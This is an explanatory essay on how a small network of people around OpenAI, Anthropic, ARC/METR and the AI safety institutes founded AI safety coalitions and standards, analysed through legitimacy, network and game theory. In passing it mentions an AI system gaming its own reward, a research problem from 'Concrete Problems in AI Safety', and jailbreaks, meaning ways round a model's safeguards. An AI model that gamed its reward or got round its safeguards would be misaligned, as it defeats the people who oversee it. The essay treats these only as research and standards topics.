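# Small personal networks as founders of AI safety coalitions and standards

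## How can a few people who know each other found a standard?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of the most capable AI models, in a joint statement on 26 July 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). By 2025 its board had six members, each from a different company (Frontier Model Forum, *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, 2025).

A few dozen people who know one another, and who work at or close to the largest AI companies, wrote the first versions of many of the safety rules that AI companies follow. Their drafts have since spread to other companies and into law. A personal network is a group of people who share employers, funders, boards, training or friendship, whether or not any organisation joins them. The founding network of a coalition or a standard is the personal network whose members started it or wrote its first draft.

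On first meeting this arrangement it is easy to conclude that nobody else could write the rules. The people who train the largest models see test results, failures and security problems that outsiders learn of late or never. The founding companies made this argument themselves. In Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the same statement on Google's site, they promised to draw on their "technical and operational expertise", and Anna Makanju of OpenAI added that the Forum was well placed to act quickly. Outsiders have given the argument about speed some support. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who named the pace and complexity of the technology among the main difficulties for the established international bodies. (The interviews centred on fairness in language models, so they bear only indirectly on catastrophic risks.)

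A standard founded this way can also look like companies writing rules for themselves. The person who drafts a safety threshold works for a firm whose products the threshold might delay, and a rule can also burden a rival more than the company that wrote it. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Some in the industry feared that it would raise a barrier to entry and keep competitors out of standard-setting, especially the developers of open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site The Information.

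The people who know enough to draft a standard also have a stake in it. Their expertise doesn't show that they are disinterested, but they may still have been the only people who could do the work.

### The companies and their safety frameworks

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. In 2025, Amazon, Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Llama), Microsoft and OpenAI (ChatGPT) had seats on the Forum's board. xAI, which makes Grok, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek did not. Four of the six board members worked in policy or public affairs, which somewhat weakens the idea that engineers are writing rules for engineers. However, the Forum also convenes working groups of technical specialists from inside and outside its member firms.

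"Frontier" has no fixed meaning. In 2023 the founding companies of the Frontier Model Forum reserved the word for models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, which, read literally, excludes nearly everything on the market. For membership, the Forum now counts a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum's *Our mission* describes this definition as deliberately broad. Legislators have preferred to use the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The European Union sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*. The choice of definition determines which companies a rule binds or which may join the group that writes it.

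These laboratories' safety work typically produces a frontier safety framework, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a "frontier AI framework". It is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and, if it finds them, what precautions it takes before going further. The Forum has published technical reports on the main parts of these frameworks, and biology is a good example of how the parts fit together.

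A company first decides which risks to track and sets a threshold for each, such as the level of biological skill at which a model may need closer study or stronger safeguards. It then runs capability assessments to see where a model stands, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, with photographs and micrographs, on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. If the model crosses a threshold, the company applies mitigations, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or better protecting its parameters from theft. Outsiders also check some of this work, which is called third-party assessment. Each part requires judgement, especially setting the thresholds, and in a framework the company is judging itself.

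### Norms, standards and the bodies that make them

A norm is an expectation about conduct that a group shares and enforces mainly by approval and blame. Security researchers, for instance, expect one another to tell a company about a flaw in its software before telling the public, and think badly of those who don't. The organisation theorists Ahrne and Brunsson write in *Organization Unbound* that norms emerge slowly and have no clear origin, whereas a rule is a decision, usually written, by someone others can identify.

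A standard is a written specification of a product, test or procedure, meant for repeated use by many parties. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. The two international bodies behind it, ISO and IEC, define a standard more narrowly, as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". By that definition, the Frontier Model Forum has never published a standard. Yet Roberts and Ziosi say that technical reports from groups like the Forum often work much as formal standards do, and that this overlap is one reason companies have been slow to adopt the formal ones. The broader definition is therefore more useful for AI safety. It also covers documents such as the Forum's scale for rating cyber "jailbreaks", or ways around a model's safeguards. The Forum's members wrote version 1.0 of the scale, and the Forum then opened it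 to public comment until 21 December 2026.

Some standards hold simply because most of an industry uses them, with no formal body having adopted them. These are de facto standards, and Microsoft Windows on desktop computers is the example that Botzem and Dobusch (2012), in *Standardization Cycles*, examine. The opposite case is the de jure standard, which a formal organisation ratifies through its official procedures, as Electronic Design explains in *What’s The Difference Between De Jure And De Facto Standards?*

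Three kinds of organisation recur in the history of AI safety rules. One is the industry coalition, which its member companies fund and govern. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's member firms pay its fees and supply its board, and it has the US tax status of a business association.

A formal standards body is an organisation with published rules for participation, comment and consensus, such as ISO or its European counterpart CEN-CENELEC. Technical experts work in specialised committees, and a draft passes through several stages before approval. Consumer groups, labour representatives and environmental organisations may take part alongside manufacturers, but formal rules alone do not ensure public participation. Buthe notes in *Standards for Global Markets* (2010) that non-commercial interests tend to have too few seats.

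A self-regulatory organisation goes further than either, since it both makes rules for its members and enforces them. The industry funds it, and sometimes a public regulator oversees it. The standard American example is FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that FINRA was the model for the planned authority. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Google and Anthropic. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies meant to go ahead without government oversight, so the resemblance to FINRA is only partial.

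### How a network acts before an organisation exists

Ahrne and Brunsson argue that something is an organisation when people have decided how it works. Any lasting relationship needs some way to settle who belongs, what people expect of each other, whether they meet those expectations, what happens if they don't, and who leads. In an organisation people decide these matters, whereas in a network the answers emerge from habit and acquaintance.

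| What a lasting relationship needs | In an organisation | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing who belongs | Membership | Friendship |
| Shared expectations | Rules | Norms |
| Knowing what the others do | Monitoring | Gossip |
| Consequences | Formal sanctions and rewards | Respect, contempt, exclusion |
| Someone to take the lead | Hierarchy | Status, charisma, control of resources |

Friends who want to write a safety policy need no charter, budget or vote on who may attend, and they already have a fair idea of whose judgement to trust. This largely explains why a network can move first. A standard also needs very little organisation, so two people can write one. Ahrne and Brunsson class standards as "partial organisation" because a standard can consist of rules alone, addressed to anyone for whom they are relevant, with no members and nobody checking compliance.

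The drawback of networks is that they have no names or natural boundaries and do not announce what they are doing. Ahrne and Brunsson borrow the word "silent" to describe them. People who dislike a decision can protest to whoever made it, but when a document grows out of conversations among acquaintances, outsiders may not learn that anyone was making choices until those choices have been made.

When such conversations lead to an institution, they usually do so in four steps: someone writes a draft, friends comment on it, employers sign it, and an institution forms. The Model Context Protocol, a specification for connecting AI models to other software, went through all four in about thirteen months. It has little to do with safety, but its origins are easy to trace.

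According to Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?*, David Soria Parra, who worked at Anthropic, had grown tired of copying code back and forth between the Claude application and his programming software. He recognised this as a general problem. If each of M applications needs its own connector to each of N tools, programmers must write M × N connectors. With a shared format, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of M + N. Ten applications and twenty tools would then need 30 connectors instead of 200.

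Soria Parra pitched the idea to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, and the two designed the protocol together. In November 2024, with support from their employer, Anthropic, they released it for anyone to use. On 9 December 2025, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, announced the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) as a neutral home for the protocol and for related projects from Block and OpenAI. The protocol already existed when eight companies, including Anthropic, each paid $350,000 for what The Stack quotes as "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects".

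A safety rule may not spread as easily as a connecting standard, which companies adopt because each gains from being connected. Roberts and Ziosi point out that standards that protect other people from harm typically need pressure from regulators, customers or concern for reputation. A good draft of a safety standard can therefore stall at the third step, when it reaches an employer who would have to pay for it.

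Still, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI began in much the same order. The three companies were discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Later that month, 李 reported that a working group was considering candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser while the terms of membership were still undecided.

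### Legitimacy, capture and diffusion

Rules that begin like this can be judged by who took part in making them, how they made the decision, and how well the rules work. Political scientists treat these as three sources of legitimacy, the right to make rules for others. In 1970 Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which comes from the participation of the people a government serves, from output legitimacy, which comes from governing effectively on their behalf. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput" legitimacy, or process legitimacy, which depends on what happens in between: whether the procedure works, whether those who run it are accountable, whether others can see into it, and whether it is open to groups beyond the usual ones.

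Schmidt argues that participation, results and process do not trade off evenly. Strength in either participation or results may make up for weakness in the other. A good process earns little credit and will not make up for a bad policy, but a biased or corrupt one throws doubt on everything else, however many people took part and however well the policy works. Schmidt developed this argument for the European Union. If it also holds elsewhere, a small founding network has more to lose from secrecy than it can gain from orderly procedure.

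When these ideas are applied to private standards, it is hard to say who counts as "the people". Botzem and Dobusch use a definition from the sociologist Renate Mayntz, under which input legitimacy exists if those who are subject to a regulation take part in devising it. A rule that six laboratories write for themselves meets that definition very well but does badly under Scharpf's, because the people whom a dangerous model might harm had no part in it. Much of the dispute over expertise and self-interest is about which of these groups should have taken part in writing the rule.

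Output legitimacy is harder to establish for a biological risk threshold than for a software compatibility standard. Anyone can see whether two programs work together, but a threshold succeeds when no harm occurs, and there might have been no harm without it.

Capture is the steering of rules toward the interests of those they bind and away from the public's. An example would be laboratories setting a danger threshold just above the level their next models would reach, so that those models are not delayed. Industry authorship alone is not capture. Showing capture requires some idea of what a rule in the public interest would have looked like, which is often disputed for a technology this new.

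Diffusion is the spread of a rule to other companies, bodies and laws. Botzem and Dobusch describe it as half of a cycle. As more people use a standard, it becomes more useful for coordination, which strengthens its output legitimacy and attracts more users. The standard-setters revise it along the way. Once a standard is widely used, it can remain in use despite doubts about who wrote it. It also becomes less voluntary, because customers, business partners or governments begin to insist on it.

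Governments can turn a standard from advice into a legal duty by citing it in legislation. The European Union's AI Act takes a milder approach. Companies that follow standards from CEN and CENELEC will receive a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities will start by assuming that they are obeying the law. Many of these European standards are based on earlier ISO and IEC standards.

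## Who founded the AI safety coalitions, and how were they connected?

Several people who later founded AI safety bodies attended the same conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that had opened the year before, invited several dozen researchers, philosophers and executives to discuss the long-term future of AI. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever attended, and eleven months later they helped found OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and the computer scientist Francesca Rossi also attended, and helped start the Partnership on AI in 2016. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, was another guest, and he appears at almost every later stage. Within two weeks of the meeting, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants.

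The institute's next big meeting, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, brought together more than 100 people, who agreed on 23 principles for AI. The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90% of participants supported it. Under one principle, developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards, but the list doesn't define those standards, and nobody checks whether the signatories comply.

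Suleyman and Rossi attended the same conference before they founded a coalition together. This is weak evidence of a network, since a few days at a conference don't make two people allies.

### From the Partnership on AI to METR

That coalition began on 28 September 2016, when Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced a non-profit to work out good practice in AI. *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016) lists Suleyman, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Rossi (by then at IBM), Yann LeCun of Facebook and Ralf Herbrich of Amazon as founders. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) adds Greg Corrado of Google and names Suleyman and Horvitz as co-chairs. Most of the founders ran research. Herbrich, for example, directed machine learning at Amazon, and Horvitz headed Microsoft's laboratory in Redmond. By contrast, the Frontier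 Model Forum's board nine years later consisted mostly of policy and public affairs staff.

The Partnership already had some overlap with the Puerto Rico organisers. Rossi sat on the Future of Life Institute's science advisory board, as did the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Conn quotes welcoming the Partnership.

Fortune (2016) reported that each founding company had one seat on a board of ten, and that the group said it did not intend to lobby governments. The companies promised several years of funding without saying how much. Horvitz told Xconomy, in *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, that people from policy, law and science would balance the corporate directors. This happened to a fair extent. A later list of directors on the Partnership on AI's website includes people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the MacArthur Foundation and two universities.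 It also includes Horvitz, Rossi and Corrado, three of the original six.

The connection between OpenAI and Anthropic is easier to trace through shared authorship of a paper than through board memberships. In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned broad worries about AI into five technical problems, such as how to stop a system from gaming its own reward. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit it with defining the field's technical agenda. Schulman had co-founded OpenAI the previous December, and Amodei, Christiano and Olah joined him there over the next few years.

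Around the turn of 2021, Amodei and Olah left OpenAI with Amodei's sister Daniela and several other colleagues, and together they founded Anthropic. Christiano also left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems in line with human interests. Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, led a project inside ARC that tested companies' models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Paul Christiano* confirms that this project, ARC Evals, became the independent evaluator METR, and that Christiano served on its board and advised it.

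By 2023, then, two competing laboratories and the best-known outside evaluator all had founders who had once worked at OpenAI.

### Shared funders

For years, much of the money for this work came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. In March 2017 it announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation disclosed at the time that Dario Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister, Daniela. It deserves credit for disclosing these ties, which a list of directors would not have shown.

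Open Philanthropy also funded Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Other donors also connected people in this circle. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund, which closed when his exchange went bankrupt that year.

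Groups that share a funder may not be closely connected, though. A foundation that supports most of the groups in a small field will link nearly all of them on paper, including some whose staff have never met. The field also depends less on a single source of money than it once did. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of the field's publications and grants, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups.

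### Moves into government

In June 2023 the British government department responsible for AI employed one specialist in frontier models, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a doctorate to take the job. According to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a new unit in the same department, the unit hired several researchers within eleven weeks. They had worked at Microsoft, DeepMind and three research groups that Open Philanthropy had funded: the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research. The Taskforce also partnered with ARC Evals.

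The report argues that a neutral third party must develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Some of the new testers had worked for those companies, and ARC Evals had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. It's hard to see where else a department with one specialist could have found people who knew how to do the work. The Taskforce also looked more widely, bringing in a research director from Oxford and an advisory board that included a family doctor and the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

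The Taskforce became the UK's AI Safety Institute that November, and the United States and Japan set up similar bodies. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports a criticism that the institutes' relations with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. None of these first institutes had regulatory powers, so any bias would affect which tests they chose and how they reported the results, and outsiders would struggle to detect it.

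### Two careers

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. When Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast that December, he was working at ARC, advising Open Philanthropy, holding a research post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and serving on the board of Ought, another research non-profit.

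In 2023 Christiano joined the Taskforce's advisory board. He also became one of the five initial trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect some of Anthropic's directors and, in time, a majority of them. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's board chose the five after a year-long search. Christiano was thus advising a government on model testing while helping to oversee one of the companies whose models needed testing, and the evaluator that had developed inside his own non-profit worked with both.

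To guard against conflicts of interest, the trustees had no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Taskforce applied its department's rules on such conflicts. In April 2024 Christiano left the Trust to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to a statement in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Another trustee, Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, had already left because of possible conflicts with RAND's policy work.

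In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, and the committee that oversees safety across the company. He remained a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the American institute is now called, but recuses himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal deals with the conflict, but the government loses his help with designing and running such evaluations, which NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) described as his job when he first joined.

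Paul Christiano still seems critical of the industry despite his new seat on OpenAI's board. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports him saying that AI companies, including OpenAI, are not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

Jade Leung helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford. She then worked on governance at OpenAI and moved in 2023 to what is now the UK's AI Security Institute. She became its chief technology officer and later also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. At the end of September 2026 she stepped back from both full-time posts for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed at the institute as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's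 Hoover Institution.

### Counting the ties

Careers like these are only anecdotes, since anyone can pick two well-connected people. A more systematic method starts with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each organisation, with a 1 where the person has held a post and a 0 where they haven't. The table below covers five people with public posts. It counts the Taskforce and the institute it became as one organisation, and likewise ARC and ARC Evals, and the American institute under its two names.

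| | OpenAI | ARC | Anthropic's Trust | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Beth Barnes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jade Leung | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Jason Matheny | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying two people's entries column by column and adding the results gives the number of organisations they share. For Christiano and Leung, the sum is 1×1 + 1×0 + 1×0 + 1×1 + 1×0 = 2, because they share OpenAI and the UK institute. Six of the ten pairs share at least one organisation. The same calculation on two columns gives the number of people two organisations share. For example, OpenAI and ARC share Christiano and Barnes.

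All ten pairs of organisations share at least one person, but eight of them are linked only through Christiano. The other two pairs are OpenAI and ARC, which also share Barnes, and OpenAI and the UK institute, which also share Leung. Without Christiano, Matheny would have no tie to anyone else in the table.

The example is also biased, because these five people were chosen for their prominence in this story. Complete membership lists are a fairer test. The Partnership on AI had six founding leaders, Anthropic's Trust had five initial trustees, and the Taskforce announced seven initial advisers. Seventeen different people filled these 18 seats, and only Christiano appears on two of the lists.

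The description "a few dozen people who know one another" is about right on the number. Adding the dozen or so founders of OpenAI, the handful who founded Anthropic and the Forum's six directors brings the total to roughly forty. The total depends on which bodies count, and including everyone who went to Asilomar would more than double it. The people around OpenAI, ARC and Anthropic do know one another, but shared board seats provide little evidence that all forty do.

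The method misses some ties, such as Karnofsky and Christiano having shared a house, and it leaves out co-authors unless someone adds a column for each paper. It also overstates other ties because a simple table has no dates. It would count Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, as Christiano's colleague on Anthropic's Trust, although Bernanke joined in 2026, two years after Christiano left.

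Roytburg and Miller applied a similar method to research, using papers instead of organisations. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, a neighbouring field that focuses on present harms such as biased decisions. They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

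Among the 4,564 authors who remained, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Roytburg and Miller also found that a chain of up to five collaborations could connect 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. The gap between the fields is real but less clean than the headline figure suggests, because about half of these authors had published work that used the vocabulary of both.

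In their data, the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the general pattern of scientific collaboration, in which a few people write with many others, rather than from a small group connecting the two fields.

In the study's sample, 9,634 authors had only safety papers, so the research field is far larger than the founding network. The study is less useful for learning about the founders because it leaves out preprints, company reports and anything before 2020. It therefore excludes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 preprint.

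### Do they think alike?

Shared posts don't show that people hold the same beliefs. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts with a recognised claim to knowledge that policymakers need. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) argues that such communities are most persuasive when the issue is uncertain, when they have access to decision-makers, when policy is at an early or technical stage, and when they are more united than their competitors. In mid-2023 the British government had a single specialist and a summit to prepare, which met the first three conditions almost perfectly.

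It is harder to say whether the experts were united. The main study of the question is by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. To learn how the AI safety community forms and keeps itself going, they examined online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They traced the community's ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to future generations; and the study of threats to human survival.

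Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into a single epistemic community. In their account, community building and research reinforce each other. They give the example of a student who joins a reading group, takes a job at an AI company to reduce risk, and keeps reading safety papers on the community's forums. Because members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas reach all three.

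This is good evidence of a shared culture, and it explains how someone could move from ARC to a government institute without learning a new vocabulary. It doesn't measure how many people belong or how often they get their way. Ahmed and colleagues also chose to study one community closely and leave out parallel ones, so we can't tell from their study whether AI safety is more inward-looking than, say, AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller's figures suggest that the two are fairly similar. In their data, 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, compared with 68.2% for ethics.

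Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, accepts much of the description but points out that members come from many countries and professions, and that some of them would lose money under strict rules, which makes it harder to dismiss the group as a clique with one interest. He also doubts the group's power, since its best-known effort at the time, an open letter asking for a pause in AI development, had not slowed the companies down. That is a fair point about public campaigns, but drafting a test or advising a minister requires far fewer supporters.

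The published research also looks broader than the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) mapped which terms appear together in peer-reviewed safety papers and found four clusters, covering subjects such as trust, safe control under uncertainty and cybersecurity. It concludes that AI safety research is a natural extension of ordinary engineering safety. Both accounts can be right, because forums and prize competitions attract different people from peer-reviewed journals.

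In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. This fits the less flattering picture, but the sample is very small and one person did all the coding. Navaie also finds independent verification limited in mainstream AI research, so its absence from these papers may have little to do with this network.

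### Rivals and former colleagues

Some of the most bitter disputes in AI have been between people with strong ties. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, later founded a competitor, xAI, and sued OpenAI in 2024. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within a week. His co-founder Sutskever voted for the dismissal, as did Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy. Anthropic's founders were also former colleagues of Altman's, and the company they left to start became OpenAI's closest rival.

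The founders of the Partnership on AI also disagreed about the danger. LeCun has for years ridiculed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. That risk is among the main concerns of the Future of Life Institute, which Rossi advised. Meta, LeCun's employer until late 2025, has a seat on the Frontier Model Forum's board, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed a plan for a joint public and private AI regulator. According to 李, their opposition helped stall the plan.

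Anthropic's Trust, meanwhile, has come to draw less on the circle that supplied some of its first members. Besides Christiano, the initial trustees included Zach Robinson, who ran Effective Ventures US, an umbrella body for effective altruist projects. By 2026, the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was the only one of the original five still serving. Anthropic also lists Bernanke, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as trustees, and says the group has experience in global health, national security, law, policy and economics. The trustees now choose their own successors in consultation with the company.

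The old ties still matter for more technical posts. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for a scientific adviser for their planned standards authority. The candidates under discussion included Barnes and Christiano, according to 李, although the companies had not yet approached everyone on the list.

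## Why can a small connected group agree quickly, and what does it fail to see?

The founders of a standards body save time by considering people like Barnes and Christiano, because they already know how these people work and whether they keep their word. But people who know one another well have often read the same things and may make the same mistakes. Older research on committees supports both points. In 1951 the sociologist John James reported that, in a large bank, subgroups that took action had 6.5 members on average, while those that did not had 14. The bank's secretary told him that committees should be small for action and "relatively large when you are looking for points of view, reactions".

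### Paying for work that everyone can use

Olson (1965), in *A Theory of Groups and Organizations*, a chapter of *The Logic of Collective Action*, used James's figures to support a theory about collective goods. Everyone in a group can use these goods once they exist, including members who did not help pay for them. An example is a published test for dangerous biological knowledge in AI models, which every company would like to have but would like another company to pay for.

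Olson's rule is that a member will pay for the whole thing alone if its own gain is greater than the full cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some safety work costs 30 and is worth 100 to the industry. If there are three equal firms, each gains about 33 and would come out slightly ahead even if it paid the full 30. If there are twenty equal firms, each gains 5 and won't pay for the work alone. If one of the twenty is large enough to gain 40, it will pay, and the other nineteen will get the work for nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

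Even small groups tend to do too little. Suppose that extending the work costs another 30 and is worth another 60. Each of the three firms would gain 20, so none would do it alone, although together they would be 30 better off. They could agree to pay 10 each, but they would have to bargain and have some confidence that the others will pay. Three people who already talk every week can reach such an agreement with little effort, but Olson expected it to become harder as the number of members grows.

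The example assumes that the benefit stays at 100 however many firms share it. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, object that with many collective goods, each member's gain doesn't shrink as more members share the good. If a test costs 30 to write and each of twenty firms would gain 33 from it, any one of them has reason to pay. A larger group is then more likely to act, because it is more likely to include someone with both the interest and the money. In one of their examples, 1% of computer users would pay to connect their whole site to an early network. The chance that a site includes such a person is about 10% with 10 users and about 60% with 100.

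A safety test is closer to this case than to Olson's, since the cost of writing it barely depends on how many firms use it. Having few members therefore probably helps a group more with reaching agreement than with finding someone to pay. Oliver and Marwell also help explain how a few people can found something for a large field. In another of their calculations, users chip in for a $125 software package, and the amounts they will give vary around an average of $5. Buying the package takes the 20 most generous users in a group of 100 but only the 16 most generous in a group of 10,000, because a larger group has more people who will give unusually large amounts.

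Some agreements work only if everyone joins. Olson distinguished goods that newcomers can share without harming the others from goods that a single outsider can take away from the rest, such as a cartel's high price. A safety test is the first kind. An agreement to delay risky models is more like the cartel (and might run into antitrust law), because a company that stays out can take the others' customers. The absence of xAI and DeepSeek from the Frontier Model Forum's board therefore matters far more for a shared delay than for a shared test.

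Olson's calculation also includes only what the work is worth to the group. If a safeguard costs 30 and is worth 1,000 to the public but only 20 to each of the three firms, no firm will pay for it alone. For the same reason, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield expect AI companies to invest too little in preventing harm to people who are not their customers (*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, 2019).

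### Dealing with the same people again

Companies may also cut corners on safety to get ahead of their rivals. The simplest model of this is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two companies each decide whether to finish their safety tests before releasing an AI model. The table shows one company's payoffs, using illustrative numbers from Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's course slides, *Discounted Repeated Games*.

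| | The other finishes its tests | The other skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the tests | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Skip the tests | T = 5 | P = 1 |

In a single round, skipping pays better whatever the other company does. Both therefore skip and receive 1, although both could have had 3.

This can change if they expect to meet again. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with this one. It is low if the company is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Suppose that each company finishes its tests until the other skips, and from then on always skips its own. A company that keeps cooperating receives R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A company that skips now receives T once and P in every later round, or T + dP/(1 − d). Cooperation pays at least as well if

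R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, cooperating is worth at least as much as skipping when d is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At d = 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 and skipping is worth 9. At d = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and skipping is worth about 5.4.

Patient companies still need some trust, since the other side may refuse to cooperate from the start. At d = 0.8, cooperating is the better choice if the chance that the other company will cooperate too is at least one in seven. At d = 0.6, the chance must be at least one in two. A former colleague can judge that chance well. People may also have stronger reasons than companies to keep their promises. Staff in this field move between laboratories and government institutes, so they may later need a job from someone they misled.

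Cooperation becomes harder if companies can hide what they do. Suppose that a skipped test comes to light with probability q. Skipping gains the company T − R today, and the expected loss is q(R − P) in every later round. The condition then becomes

d ≥ (T − R)/[(T − R) + q(R − P)].

If every skipped test is discovered, the threshold is 0.5, as before. It rises to 0.67 if half are discovered and to 0.91 if only a tenth are.

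Uncertainty can also lead to punishment when nobody has cheated. Economists have mostly studied this in price-fixing, which harms the public but involves similar incentives. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel in which a low price may mean that a rival has cheated or that demand is weak. In the *Collusion with secret price cuts* experiments, players with imperfect information seemed to settle on the outcome with no cooperation, and they colluded less than players who could see everything.

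Safety promises are vaguer than prices, and Askell and colleagues point out that there may be no clear line between keeping and breaking an agreement to develop AI responsibly. They add that very rapid progress could make the contest more like a single round, which would lower d in this model. Friendship may help people interpret an ambiguous act charitably, but they can't use it to verify that a rival ran its tests.

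### What people pass on in person

Some of what a standard-writer needs to know is not written down. For about 20 years, physicists at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, continued for an unusually long time. Western laboratories tried to repeat the measurement and failed. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a Glasgow group succeeded in June 1999, after visiting Moscow and twice hosting a Russian physicist in its laboratory.

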